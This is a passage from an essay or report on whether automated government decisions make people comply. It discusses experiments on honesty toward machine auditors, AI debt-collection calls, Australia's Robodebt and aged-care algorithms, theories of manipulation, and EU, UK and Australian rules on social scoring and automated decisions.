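on average. A student who cared only about money would have reported a 6 whoever did the checking.

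A human ran the checks for some students by drawing numbered balls, and a computer program ran them for others. Some students knew the odds above, while the rest knew only that a human or a machine would decide.

| Auditor and rules | Honest | Lied a little | Lied as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, open rules | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| Machine, open rules | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% |
| Human, hidden rules | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% |
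| Machine, hidden rules | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

Students who lied told bigger lies to the machine when the rules were hidden, but it made no real difference who checked when the rules were open. The share of students who lied at all did not differ significantly across the four groups, which had only 38 to 48 members each.

These results count against the fourth premise. Most students said that humans make more errors and use more discretion than machines, so they saw the machine as the more consistent auditor, but they were no more honest with it. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that people feel less embarrassed about lying to a machine, and that hidden rules make it easier to treat the lie as a gamble. On this evidence, an authority that replaces its inspectors with software would do well to publish how the checks work. This fits the Munich experiment, in which people behaved better under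 a transparent score than under an opaque one.

The students risked only a smaller prize, and a human still looked at the card even when the program decided whether to check. Real taxpayers may also feel a duty to pay that the students did not feel towards a card game.

### Orders and debts

Other researchers have tested whether people obey direct orders from a machine as readily as from a human. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Science in Poland describes a modern version in which a robot gave the orders to one group and a human gave them to another. In both groups 90 per cent pressed all ten shock buttons. Since so few people refused the human, the robot had little room to do better. Its orders also carried the authority of the scientists who had put it there.

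Debt collection is the closest field evidence, because callers ask people for money they would rather keep. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that phoned late borrowers. The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers throughout. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected less than the human callers, with a gap of 12 per cent of the overdue debt. Humans then took over the AI's borrowers, and the gap shrank to 0.8 percentage points by day 30, but it barely narrowed further over the next 11 months. Borrowers first called by AI were also slightly more likely to pay late in later months.

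The AI callers were also less skilled than the human callers. They called less often, and their conversations were 31 seconds shorter. But skill may not explain everything, because borrowers were less likely to keep a promise to pay if they had made it to an AI. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may not feel they owe a machine anything.

Better software can overcome the difference in skill. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two field experiments in which AI agents collected 49 to 94 per cent more than human workers when they displayed an emotion that suited the case. But the lender did not disclose that the agents were AI, so deference to a machine can't explain their success. In a study by Luo and others that Choi and colleagues cite, AI callers sold loan renewals as well as skilled human callers did, but their success rate fell by 80 per cent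 when they began by disclosing that they were AI.

Borrowers' reactions to a lender may not predict citizens' reactions to a government. Borrowers may resent a firm for not bothering to have a person call them, yet accept an automated tax bill because the state has a stronger claim on them. They also had little reason to worry that a human caller would be biased, whereas a driver in a town with corrupt police has good reason to prefer a traffic camera to an officer.

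### The missing field evidence

None of these studies shows citizens obeying a public decision more because a machine made it. The officials and school-board members were using a tool on other people. Participants in the film and dilemma experiments received advice they could ignore. The students and borrowers did face demands or checks, but a machine made them no more compliant, and sometimes less so. The first half of the fourth premise therefore rests mainly on the modest link that Tyler and others found between perceived legitimacy and obedience to human authorities.

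A tax office could test directly whether trusting a machine makes people more likely to do what it says. An office that already uses both staff and software to assess late-payment penalties could randomly assign cases to one or the other. Everyone would get the same kind of letter, with the same penalty, reasons and right of appeal. The letters would differ only in whether they said, truthfully, that staff or software had made the decision. The office could then compare how many people in each group paid and whether they filed on time the next year. A short survey could ask how neutral they thought the decision was.

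If 80 per cent of people normally pay and the machine raised that to 82 per cent, the office would need about 6,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A sample that large is feasible, since the Bavarian church tax experiment sent letters to 35,603 people.

Payment alone would be hard to interpret, because people sometimes pay a wrong demand only because fighting it is too much trouble, as happened under Australia's automated Robodebt scheme. Behaviour that nobody enforces would be more informative. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) uses arbitrary rules to study whether people comply differently with AI and human authorities. Because an arbitrary rule has no merits of its own, it is a better test of authority than a fine that most people think drivers deserve. A public body could run a similar test with a harmless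 request, such as asking people to fill in a form in a particular order, and vary only whether an official or a program had set the rule.

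## When people comply because contesting is costly

The second half of the fourth premise is that people contest decisions less when they see them as neutral. If a government's software sent out a million demands and hardly anyone appealed, that would not by itself show the premise is true. People may pay because an appeal would take weeks, because they no longer have the documents they need, or because they fear what will happen if they lose.

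Someone who receives a demand for *D* dollars has reason to contest it if

*p* × *D* > *K*

where *p* is the chance she thinks she has of winning and *K* is what contesting costs her in time, money and worry. Suppose the demand is for A$2,000 and contesting it would cost her the equivalent of A$500. She will contest if she thinks her chance of winning is better than one in four. Trust in the computer lowers *p*, because she expects it to turn out to be right. Losing her payslips also lowers *p*, even if she is certain the computer is wrong. Long telephone queues raise *K*. In each case the authority sees only that she paid.

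The formula also suggests that small errors will mostly go unchallenged. If contesting costs A$500, even someone who is sure to win has no financial reason to fight a demand for A$300.

### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Software compared the earnings they had declared to the Department of Human Services with the yearly earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the department asked the person to explain online. If she didn't explain the difference, or agreed with the tax office's figure, the software divided her pay evenly among the fortnights in the period and recalculated her benefit. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces this account from the public inquiry's 2023 report.

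Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims benefits only while she is out of work. The benefit in this made-up example is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Next 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$600 |
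| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$200 | A$200 |

She correctly received 13 payments of A$600, or A$7,800. The software calculates that she should have received 13 payments of A$200, or A$2,600, and demands the other A$5,200. Robodebt could also add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the demand to A$5,720.

A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight all year, and hid those wages while claiming the full benefit in the second half, would have the same yearly total of A$26,000 but would really owe the A$5,200. The tax office's figure therefore can't be used to distinguish the two cases. The example assumes that the woman's employer reported her job as lasting all year. With the right dates, averaging would have put her wages in the right fortnights, but the reported dates were not always right.

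Irregular earnings are common among people on benefits. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students' earnings vary because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work. The department's own pilot suggested that 60 per cent of planned interventions would produce probably inaccurate debts because they relied on income averaging.

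### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, a difference between the two records was only a reason to look further. According to the inquiry, as quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those with the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records.

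Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years, about 14 times as many a year as earlier reviews had covered. Recipients now had to disprove the debt, using records that could be five years old and that nobody had told them to keep. The inquiry thought the earlier reviews had probably found most of the real overpayments in those years, so the new cases were less likely to involve one.

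An Australian Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The inquiry gives slightly different figures, of A$746 million reimbursed to about 381,000 people and A$1.751 billion in debts written off.

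When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, again questioned the legality of averaging in 2018, officials replied that it was the best available evidence and that they used it only when the person had not taken the opportunity to provide information. By this reasoning, the department could treat an estimate as a debt if the person did not respond. But it could often have obtained better evidence by asking employers. According to a whistleblower whose claims the inquiry recounts, staff were not even allowed to check the software's results against evidence that the person or employer had already supplied.

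### Deference or fear

It is unclear how many people challenged their debts. The inquiry found that Alan Tudge, the minister responsible in 2017, knew that a significant proportion of recipients had not entered any information and that their debts were likely to be inaccurate. This raises the question of why so many people didn't respond even at the first step.

Some people who appeared to accept the result had not agreed that they owed the debt. The woman in the example might well have confirmed, correctly, that she earned A$26,000 that year. The software would then have averaged her income and calculated a debt she did not owe.

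Not all the money the government recovered counts as compliance, because some of it came from people who had not decided to pay, whatever they thought of the computer. If people still on benefits did not arrange repayment within 28 days, the department automatically withheld part of their payments. It could also take former recipients' tax refunds or money from their bank accounts, usually through software-generated notices.

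Plenty of evidence shows that contesting was hard for those who did decide. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that disadvantage, disability or distress prevented some people from responding to the letters. Private debt collectors had incentives to mention every enforcement power the government held, including the power to stop debtors from leaving the country. The Canberra Times quotes a recipient who plainly did not defer to the automated system. She spent hours on the phone without finding anyone who would listen, and expected to have to defend herself in court. Others took out loans or sold their cars to pay within weeks, according to the BBC's *Robodebt*.

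There is much less evidence that claimants deferred to the calculation. The inquiry concluded that the scheme made many people feel like criminals. Some may have felt that way because they believed the calculation, but an accusation can also make innocent people ashamed. Some claimants may also have trusted the figure because they couldn't remember their earnings, like the people in the film experiments who accepted an AI's answers.

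Testimony to an inquiry probably also understates deference. People who paid and still thought the computer was right had no reason to come forward, unlike those who knew the government had wronged them. The testimony therefore shows that the burden of contesting and fear stopped many people from doing so, but it doesn't show that deference was rare.

Some people did contest their debts and win. Community Legal Centres Australia reports numerous decisions against averaging at the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, yet the scheme continued until 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its important first-tier decisions on social security, and that the government bring such decisions to the attention of senior officials. Without publication, a person deciding whether to appeal could not easily find out that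 others had won with the same argument, and would have underestimated her chances.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal suggests that wrong demands can be hard to resist even without a machine's authority behind them, because officials there had checked the flagged files themselves. The authorities wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families, according to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh. Parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros they did not owe, and some lost their homes. As in Australia, parents had to prove their innocence, which was hardest for those without time, money, fluent Dutch or a lawyer. This burden would have discouraged challenges whether people thought they were facing a computer or an official.

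### The aged-care tool that assessors could not override

In November 2025 Australia made another automated system mandatory, the Integrated Assessment Tool, which helps decide how much support older people receive to stay in their homes. An assessor interviews the person and records the answers. One algorithm then sets the person's funding level, and another sets their priority in the queue. Assessors could override both results until 1 November. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the decision to remove this power was made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget.

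The eight funding levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and a result one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. By the formula above, people should be willing to go to a lot of trouble to correct such a mistake. But they often don't know the reasons for their score, so they can't tell which answer to dispute.

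Even a well-argued appeal may have little chance. An official's email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) explains that decisions on funding levels must follow the methods in the rules. A reviewer who accepts the recorded answers would presumably have to reach the same level. Some applicants also have little time left. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* cites data from earlier in 2026 showing that more than 6,400 older people had died while waiting for their funding.

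People still asked for reviews. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that the department had received 834 requests for internal review since November. *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, from the opposition Nationals, says that requests had risen nearly sixfold in a year. If people contest machine decisions less because the decisions seem neutral, requests should have fallen once no human could change the result. The rise is only weak evidence against that premise, because the whole programme changed at the same time and news coverage may have prompted complaints.

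The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations. One called for a clear path to review, plain explanations and public access to the algorithms, and the other called for a body to audit automated decisions. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. He also questioned the system's reputation for even-handedness. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair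 and consistent".

Parliament has not restored the override. A bill to do so passed the Senate in July, although the governing Labor party voted against it, but Aged Care Insite reported in August that the bill had failed. The government instead expects to open a review process for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and has promised an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year. It is also planning a general framework for automated decisions. In November a Senate committee again urged changing the law to let clinicians override the results, and extended its inquiry by a year.

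### What a low rate of appeal can show

The contest rate is the share of wrong decisions that are challenged by the people affected. If an office makes 80,000 decisions and receives 800 requests for review, it can't calculate this rate without also knowing how many decisions were wrong. Those figures are roughly the scale of the aged-care tool's first five months, if assessors kept up their 2024–25 pace of just over 200,000 assessments a year.

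| Share of decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions | Highest possible contest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 | 50% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 10% |
| 40% | 32,000 | 2.5% |

These figures are upper limits, because some requests may come from people whose results were right. In every row, 1 per cent of people ask for a review, which a minister could present as evidence that 99 per cent are satisfied. The Ombudsman did not establish how often the aged-care tool was wrong, so nobody can say which row is closest to the truth.

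Even if few people are known to contest automated decisions, that doesn't explain why the rest stay silent. Some may not know that software was involved, in which case they can't be deferring to it. According to iTnews, Australia's information regulator examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did so.

A low appeal rate would be better evidence of acceptance if appealing were easy and safe. Suppose a speeding notice came with the camera's photograph, drivers could dispute it in two minutes, and losing cost nothing extra. If few drivers disputed their fines, most drivers probably thought the camera was right. But they might have accepted the same photograph from a police officer, so the low rate wouldn't show that they trusted the camera because it was a machine.

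If appeals also jump after an authority simplifies its forms or starts collecting the evidence itself, the difficulty was holding people back. The new aged-care route might provide a rough test, although it will cover only exceptional cases and its publicity could also increase appeals.

An authority that only wants payment may not care whether people pay because they trust the automated system or because they are too tired to contest it. Robodebt recovered about A$750 million without convincing anyone that it was neutral. But a court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government had to repay the money. *Accountability and justice* adds that the scheme made many people less willing to use or trust government services, so the government also lost some of the goodwill that leads people to comply without enforcement.

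## When influence becomes manipulation, and where the law draws lines

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. Robodebt took money out of people's benefits with their knowledge, whether or not they believed its calculations. An authority that relies on rewards, honours and the reputation of machines uses less force, but it can still wrong people by manipulating them.

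### Offers, threats and hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) start from the idea that one can influence a decision by changing a person's options or by changing how the person understands them. Their example is the manager of a car dealership who wants her staff to work late in summer. She can point out that customers shop later on long days, so the staff would earn more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both count as persuasion, because she acts openly and the staff can say no. Threatening to sack anyone who goes home would be coercion, because it would leave the staff only one acceptable option. An offer can also coerce if it is so strong that nobody in that position could refuse it.

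People who give in to a threat still make the decision themselves and can explain afterwards why they had no choice. Manipulation takes away that control by secretly exploiting a weakness in how people decide, so that they act without fully understanding why.

Suppose someone who loves martinis has decided not to drink. One group of friends parades the finest martinis in front of him. Susser and colleagues think this tempts him but doesn't manipulate him, because he can see what they are doing and resist it. Another group secretly agrees to post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them, and he stays sober. These friends have manipulated him, even though they helped him do what he thought best. On this account, a government that steers people covertly can't defend itself by showing that they ended up healthier.

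Influence can also be partly visible. When Uber drivers tried to stop work, the app might tell them they were $10 away from making $330. They could read the message, but many would not have known that the target was arbitrary or that the message exploited people's reluctance to stop just short of a goal. A city that told residents they were four points from an A could be exploiting the same reluctance.

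Some philosophers think manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. Robert Noggle holds that it means pushing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ideally should be, which can happen in plain sight. If manipulation must be hidden, a city could stop manipulating people by explaining how its message works. But on Noggle's view, the message could still be manipulative after everyone understands it, as long as it makes them want points they have no good reason to want.

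### Two discounts and a letter

Suppose a city's swimming pool has always charged 300 a year, and the city announces that anyone who volunteers for 20 hours will pay 200. This is an offer, since residents who ignore it pay what they always paid. The discount may be unfair to people with no free time, and it may crowd out other reasons for volunteering, but it isn't manipulative, because residents can weigh the hours against the money and decide.

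Suppose the city runs an after-school club that has always been free. It introduces a charge of 300 and waives it for parents with a good score. Whether this is an offer or a threat depends on what it is compared with. Compared with last year, a parent who ignores the score loses 300, so the scheme looks like a threat. If the city had run out of money and would otherwise have charged everyone, the waiver leaves parents with a good score better off, so it looks like an offer. If the law entitled every child to a free place, the city is requiring a good score or a payment for something it already owed, whatever the state of its budget.

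The scheme also affects richer and poorer parents differently. A well-paid parent can choose to pay the 300. A parent who can't afford it, and can't work without the club, has no acceptable alternative to keeping a good score, so the rule coerces her. So far the city has manipulated neither parent, because it has hidden nothing. It would be manipulating them if it advertised the discount and played down the new charge, counting on parents to judge the scheme by the advertised saving.

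Eva is the poorest applicant for an emergency grant, but she is ranked last because the welfare office's goal was to prevent evictions. The office writes to her that "the system has assessed your case as low priority". This is true, but if the office chose the wording because people argue less with a computer, it has hidden a choice she had good reason to dispute and exploited a belief that computers are neutral. That is manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account, which doesn't require the manipulator to make anyone believe something false. A clerk who used the same phrase out of habit might mislead Eva but would not be manipulating her.

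The letter is also agency laundering, since it shields the manager who chose the goal. Calling it manipulation adds the claim that the office interfered with Eva's decision about whether to appeal. People don't reliably defer to machines, so the letter might well fail to sway her, but the attempt would still be disrespectful.

### Danaher's argument about algocracy

An authority could avoid manipulating anyone and still make decisions that people can't understand. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in decisions. He separates the worry that people's data is collected and used covertly, which he calls hiddenness, from the worry that people can't follow the reasons for a decision, which he calls opacity. A person could agree to every use of her data and still face an opaque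 decision.

Danaher's argument from opacity has three steps:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both.
3. Therefore this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second step with an Amazon warehouse. Older warehouses kept books with books, so a worker could learn the layout. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space and records the location, which wastes less room. Workers know why the system exists, but can't find anything without it. He fears that, as useful systems accumulate, public decisions could come to depend on them in the same way.

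Danaher argues that citizens need to know more than roughly what a system does, for instance that it picks out likely tax evaders. An authority that coerces people must treat them as moral equals, he says, which requires letting them examine and criticise the factors it relies on. He doubts that authorities can easily do this. Many systems are confidential because of trade secrets or fear that people will game them, the results of programs that learn from data often can't be explained, and each new program runs on top of others that nobody understands as a whole.

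*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity undermines a government's legitimacy only when it leads the government to violate the public's rights or its duties to the public. It adds that algorithms don't seem to be bound by such duties in the relevant sense. This would be a weak defence for a government, because its officials are still bound by those duties when they choose to use an algorithm. For example, if a claimant has a right to reasons, an office violates that right when it can't give any.

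### The case for published incentives

Danaher's second step is much weaker for simple systems. Anyone can read a table that gives 50 points for 300 hours of volunteering and work out what another ten hours would bring. An official with discretion may be harder to understand. In Longshan, for example, the cleaners could not have learned from any published rule how much their scores depended on connections.

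Openly adopted incentives therefore arguably respect citizens more than discretion does. A resident who knows the reward or penalty attached to a choice can plan around it, refuse it, or campaign to change it. She doesn't have to please anybody or guess what an official wants to hear. If an elected council debated the scheme, she also had some say in it before it applied to her. On the related question of perceived legitimacy, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that publishing rules, keeping them stable and applying them consistently are visible signs that power isn't arbitrary.

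Danaher discusses a similar defence by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that automation can protect minorities by limiting the discretion of biased officials. Zarsky also suggests that some of the unease about automated profiling comes from a privileged majority, who could rely on human officials to scrutinise other people instead. Danaher doesn't endorse this defence, because programmers can build their own biases into a system. But he accepts that algorithms may bring fairer procedures as well as better results, and he thinks societies should weigh those gains against the loss of understanding and participation. He doesn't recommend simply resisting such systems.

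The defence succeeds against discretion, but only for stable rules that people can read. It doesn't support a planner that changes its incentives every month. Consistency also doesn't help people whom a rule deliberately treats badly, such as the petitioners in Meritown. And a council vote doesn't help the parent who can't afford the after-school club if most voters can. Abiri accepts that formal consistency is not enough. He also wants the public to recognise who wrote the rules, to get reasons it can understand, and to have a real chance of getting decisions reviewed.

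### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, including some kinds of manipulation and social scoring. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and two days later the European Commission issued its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are non-binding, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) points out, but they are the fullest official account of what the bans mean.

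The ban on manipulation applies only when all of these conditions hold:

- Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
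- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban is in one way broader than Susser and colleagues' account, because it also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. It can apply even when nobody intends to manipulate. The European Commission explains that a system may learn manipulative techniques by itself, for instance from its training data or from the feedback used to train it. An authority that let software search for the messages that bring in the most money could therefore break the law unintentionally, as could one that used the personalised hypernudges that worried Yeung.

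The requirement of significant harm makes the ban much narrower. The Commission says that a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking falls outside the ban, because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. The friends who secretly posted articles about calories would fall outside the ban for the same reason. A tax office that covertly exploited people's biases to make them file on time probably would too, since filing on time does them no significant harm. So the law mainly protects people from the harm manipulation causes, while Susser and colleagues object to the loss of control over one's own decisions.

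The ban also does little about claims of neutrality. The deceptive technique has to come from the AI system, so Eva's letter doesn't qualify if an official drafted it, even though losing a home is a significant harm. Nor does a minister's speech about incorruptible software. A benefits chatbot that told Eva no human had chosen the ranking would come closer, but the regulator would still need grounds to think that the falsehood was likely to impair her decision about appealing and to cause her serious loss.

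### The EU's ban on social scoring

The ban on social scoring also covers the marketing, supply or use of an AI system. It applies only if the system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics, and the resulting score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment. That treatment must also occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour, or both.

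The Commission says treatment counts as "unfavourable" if people fare worse than others, for example by being selected for inspection because of their score, even if they suffer no particular harm. A scheme can still fall under the ban when a human official is involved, as long as the AI's output plays a sufficiently important role in the score. The ban applies to companies as well as governments, and also when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it.

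One of the Commission's examples of a banned practice closely resembles the harsher Chinese pilots. A municipality scores how trustworthy its residents are, then withdraws benefits from those with low scores or puts them under closer surveillance. It marks residents down for conduct such as volunteering too little, returning library books late and putting rubbish out on the wrong day. In another example, a welfare agency estimates the risk of fraud from a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media. By contrast, an insurer may charge a driver more because a device in the car recorded speeding, provided the increase is proportionate to the risk.

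Older law had already stopped some scoring systems. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a government system that profiled people to find likely benefit fraud. The legal scholar Vigorito (2023) notes that the court found a violation of the right to privacy even though specific legislation had authorised the system.

The ban on social scoring also has gaps. It covers only AI systems, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A city that adds up points from a fixed table, as Meritown did, might therefore escape the ban, however harsh the table. The ban also does not affect evaluations carried out for a specific purpose in accordance with EU and national law. This resembles China's requirement that penalties have a legal basis, but national laws in the EU must themselves comply with EU law, including its fundamental rights.

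Enforcement may also be weaker against governments than against companies. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides whether, and to what extent, its own public authorities can be fined. Anyone affected can still complain to the national regulator, and in an inspection the system's provider and user have to show that the scoring is justified.

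### Bologna's wallet of rewards

An authority might hope to avoid the ban by giving only rewards. The Italian city of Bologna planned such a scheme, the "smart citizen wallet", in 2022. According to LabParlamento's *Cittadinanza a punti, altolà dal Garante privacy*, residents could choose to join, collect credits and spend them on rewards from the city and its approved partners. In an earlier, more modest trial in Rome, residents could earn points only by buying bus and metro tickets without cash and by evaluating the city's digital services online, according to the German weekly Jungle World.

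On 8 June 2022 Italy's data protection authority announced it had opened inquiries into the wallet and two other projects. It was concerned that profiling could lead to a kind of "citizenship by points", with negative legal consequences for people's rights and freedoms, including those of vulnerable people. The concern applied most directly to the town of Fidenza, which planned to score tenants in public housing. A family with a bad enough score could lose its lease. The third project asked people in Bologna to share data about their journeys in return for prizes from private partners.

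Vigorito ranks such schemes by intensity. The most intense combine data from very different parts of life into one score, while milder ones cover a narrow field or give no score at all. He also questions the organisers' description of the travel project as "data altruism". EU rules on data altruism let people be compensated only for the costs of sharing their data, so sharing it for a prize is arguably a sale rather than a donation.

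The wallet is a useful test of the AI Act's limits, although the inquiries began before the Act existed. Joining was voluntary, but the Act's ban on social scoring has no exception for people who consent. Vigorito pointed out that the draft Act's ban covered only scores of people's trustworthiness, which would have left out many schemes. The final text dropped that restriction.

A better defence is that the wallet might not classify anyone, since a balance of credits that residents earn and spend may reveal no more about them than the stamps on a coffee card. But a city that uses the balance to judge residents' virtue is evaluating people. *Cittadinanza a punti e social scoring* (Citino, 2022) describes the wallet as a "digital licence" that would identify the most virtuous of the residents who signed up and give higher scores to those whose conduct was impeccable.

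The Commission says that missing out on a reward may count as unfavourable treatment, because preferring some people implies treating others less favourably. It gives priority for housing as an example. But it says the ban does not cover an online shop that gives faster refunds to customers who buy a lot and return little, because the advantage is proportionate and everyone else can still use the standard process.

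Applying this reasoning to some invented schemes, and assuming that an AI system does the scoring, suggests the following results:

| Scheme | Do others keep ordinary access? | Is the reward related to the conduct? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular bus users get cheaper bus tickets | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Regular bus users get cheaper theatre tickets | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Volunteers with no traffic fines avoid a new charge for the after-school club | No | No | Probably banned |
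| The city publishes a list of its best-scoring residents, with no other reward | Yes | No other reward | Probably allowed |

It is unclear whether the theatre tickets would be banned. Either of the two kinds of banned treatment is enough on its own, so even a small reward could be banned if a city bases it on data from a different part of life. The city can't rely on the shop example, because the shop based refunds on purchases and returns, so the data and the reward came from the same context. However, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, and a court might not consider paying the normal price for a play to be unfavourable treatment.

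The ban does little about prestige, as the list of names shows. People left off the list get the same city services as before. If neighbours think less of them, as participants did of low scorers in Genevsky's experiments, the harm comes from many private judgements that no regulator can easily attribute to the city. If landlords began to require tenants to be on the list, the case for a ban would be stronger, because the score would affect access to housing.

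### The GDPR's right to a human decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI. Its Article 22, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* summarises it, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decision-making. The right covers decisions that have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

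The exception for decisions authorised by law matters most for a government, because it can ask parliament to pass such a law. The significance threshold also excludes many rewards. Losing a welfare payment clearly qualifies, but missing out on a cheap theatre ticket hardly does, and neither does a modest public rank with no other consequences. An authority could therefore influence people through many small rewards, none significant enough to trigger the right.

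The word "solely" used to be another loophole. A German woman was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated probabilities and that the lender made the decision. On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective protection, because the agency could say that it decided nothing and the lender could not explain the score.

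The same reasoning should apply to a public body that calculates fraud scores for another office. If caseworkers nearly always follow the score, their signatures don't make the decision a human one. It is still hard to say how much independent thought is enough, and regulators such as the Dutch data protection authority have begun to publish guidance on what counts as meaningful human intervention.

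On 27 February 2025 the court ruled on what people can learn about such decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome could be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

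This ruling could help with claims of neutrality, though it doesn't address them directly. Suppose the welfare office had to tell Eva that she would have received a grant if the grant had been expected to lower her risk of eviction by 40 percentage points instead of 10. She could work out that the office was trying to prevent evictions, not to help the poorest, and that somebody must have chosen that goal. But the office would not have to defend the choice or stop calling the result objective.

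### Britain and Australia

Britain kept the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025. Public bodies and companies may now make significant decisions by software alone in many more situations. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or political opinions. In other cases, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

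The campaign group Big Brother Watch opposed the change while the bill was before the House of Commons. It argued that ordinary data can also produce discrimination, because a postcode can stand in for ethnic origin or poverty. It also warned that people would have no way to challenge mistakes, which was an overstatement, because the Act gives them that right. But under the old rule, an organisation could leave a significant decision to software only on one of a few specific grounds. Now protection depends much more on individuals objecting afterwards, as it did under Robodebt.

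The Act also does not settle when human involvement in a decision is meaningful, and ministers can make regulations on this. Big Brother Watch gives the example of a Department for Work and Pensions tool that matches each claim for a sickness benefit to a profile before a member of staff reviews the case. In its risk assessment, the department acknowledges that the review would be less meaningful if staff simply accepted the tool's suggestion. Claimants could then lose the protection against automated decisions even though no person had really decided their case.

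On 20 July 2026 the Australian government asked its attorney-general to develop a federal framework to make automated decisions by government agencies fair, accurate and transparent. It would be the country's first unified set of federal rules on the subject. According to *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»*, on the technology site iXBT, the government had not yet decided which systems the rules would cover, whether they would bind contractors, what explanations people would get, how appeals would work or who would supervise agencies.

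Australia's announced aims concern decisions, as do the GDPR and the British Act. A public honour roll may involve no decision about the people missing from it, and a minister's claim that a system is neutral isn't a decision about anyone. Australia could still cover part of this gap when it settles what an explanation must contain. If agencies had to state who chose a system's goal and what alternatives they rejected, they would find it harder to present a disputed policy as the computer's finding. They could still present it that way if they only had to explain how a result followed from a person's data.

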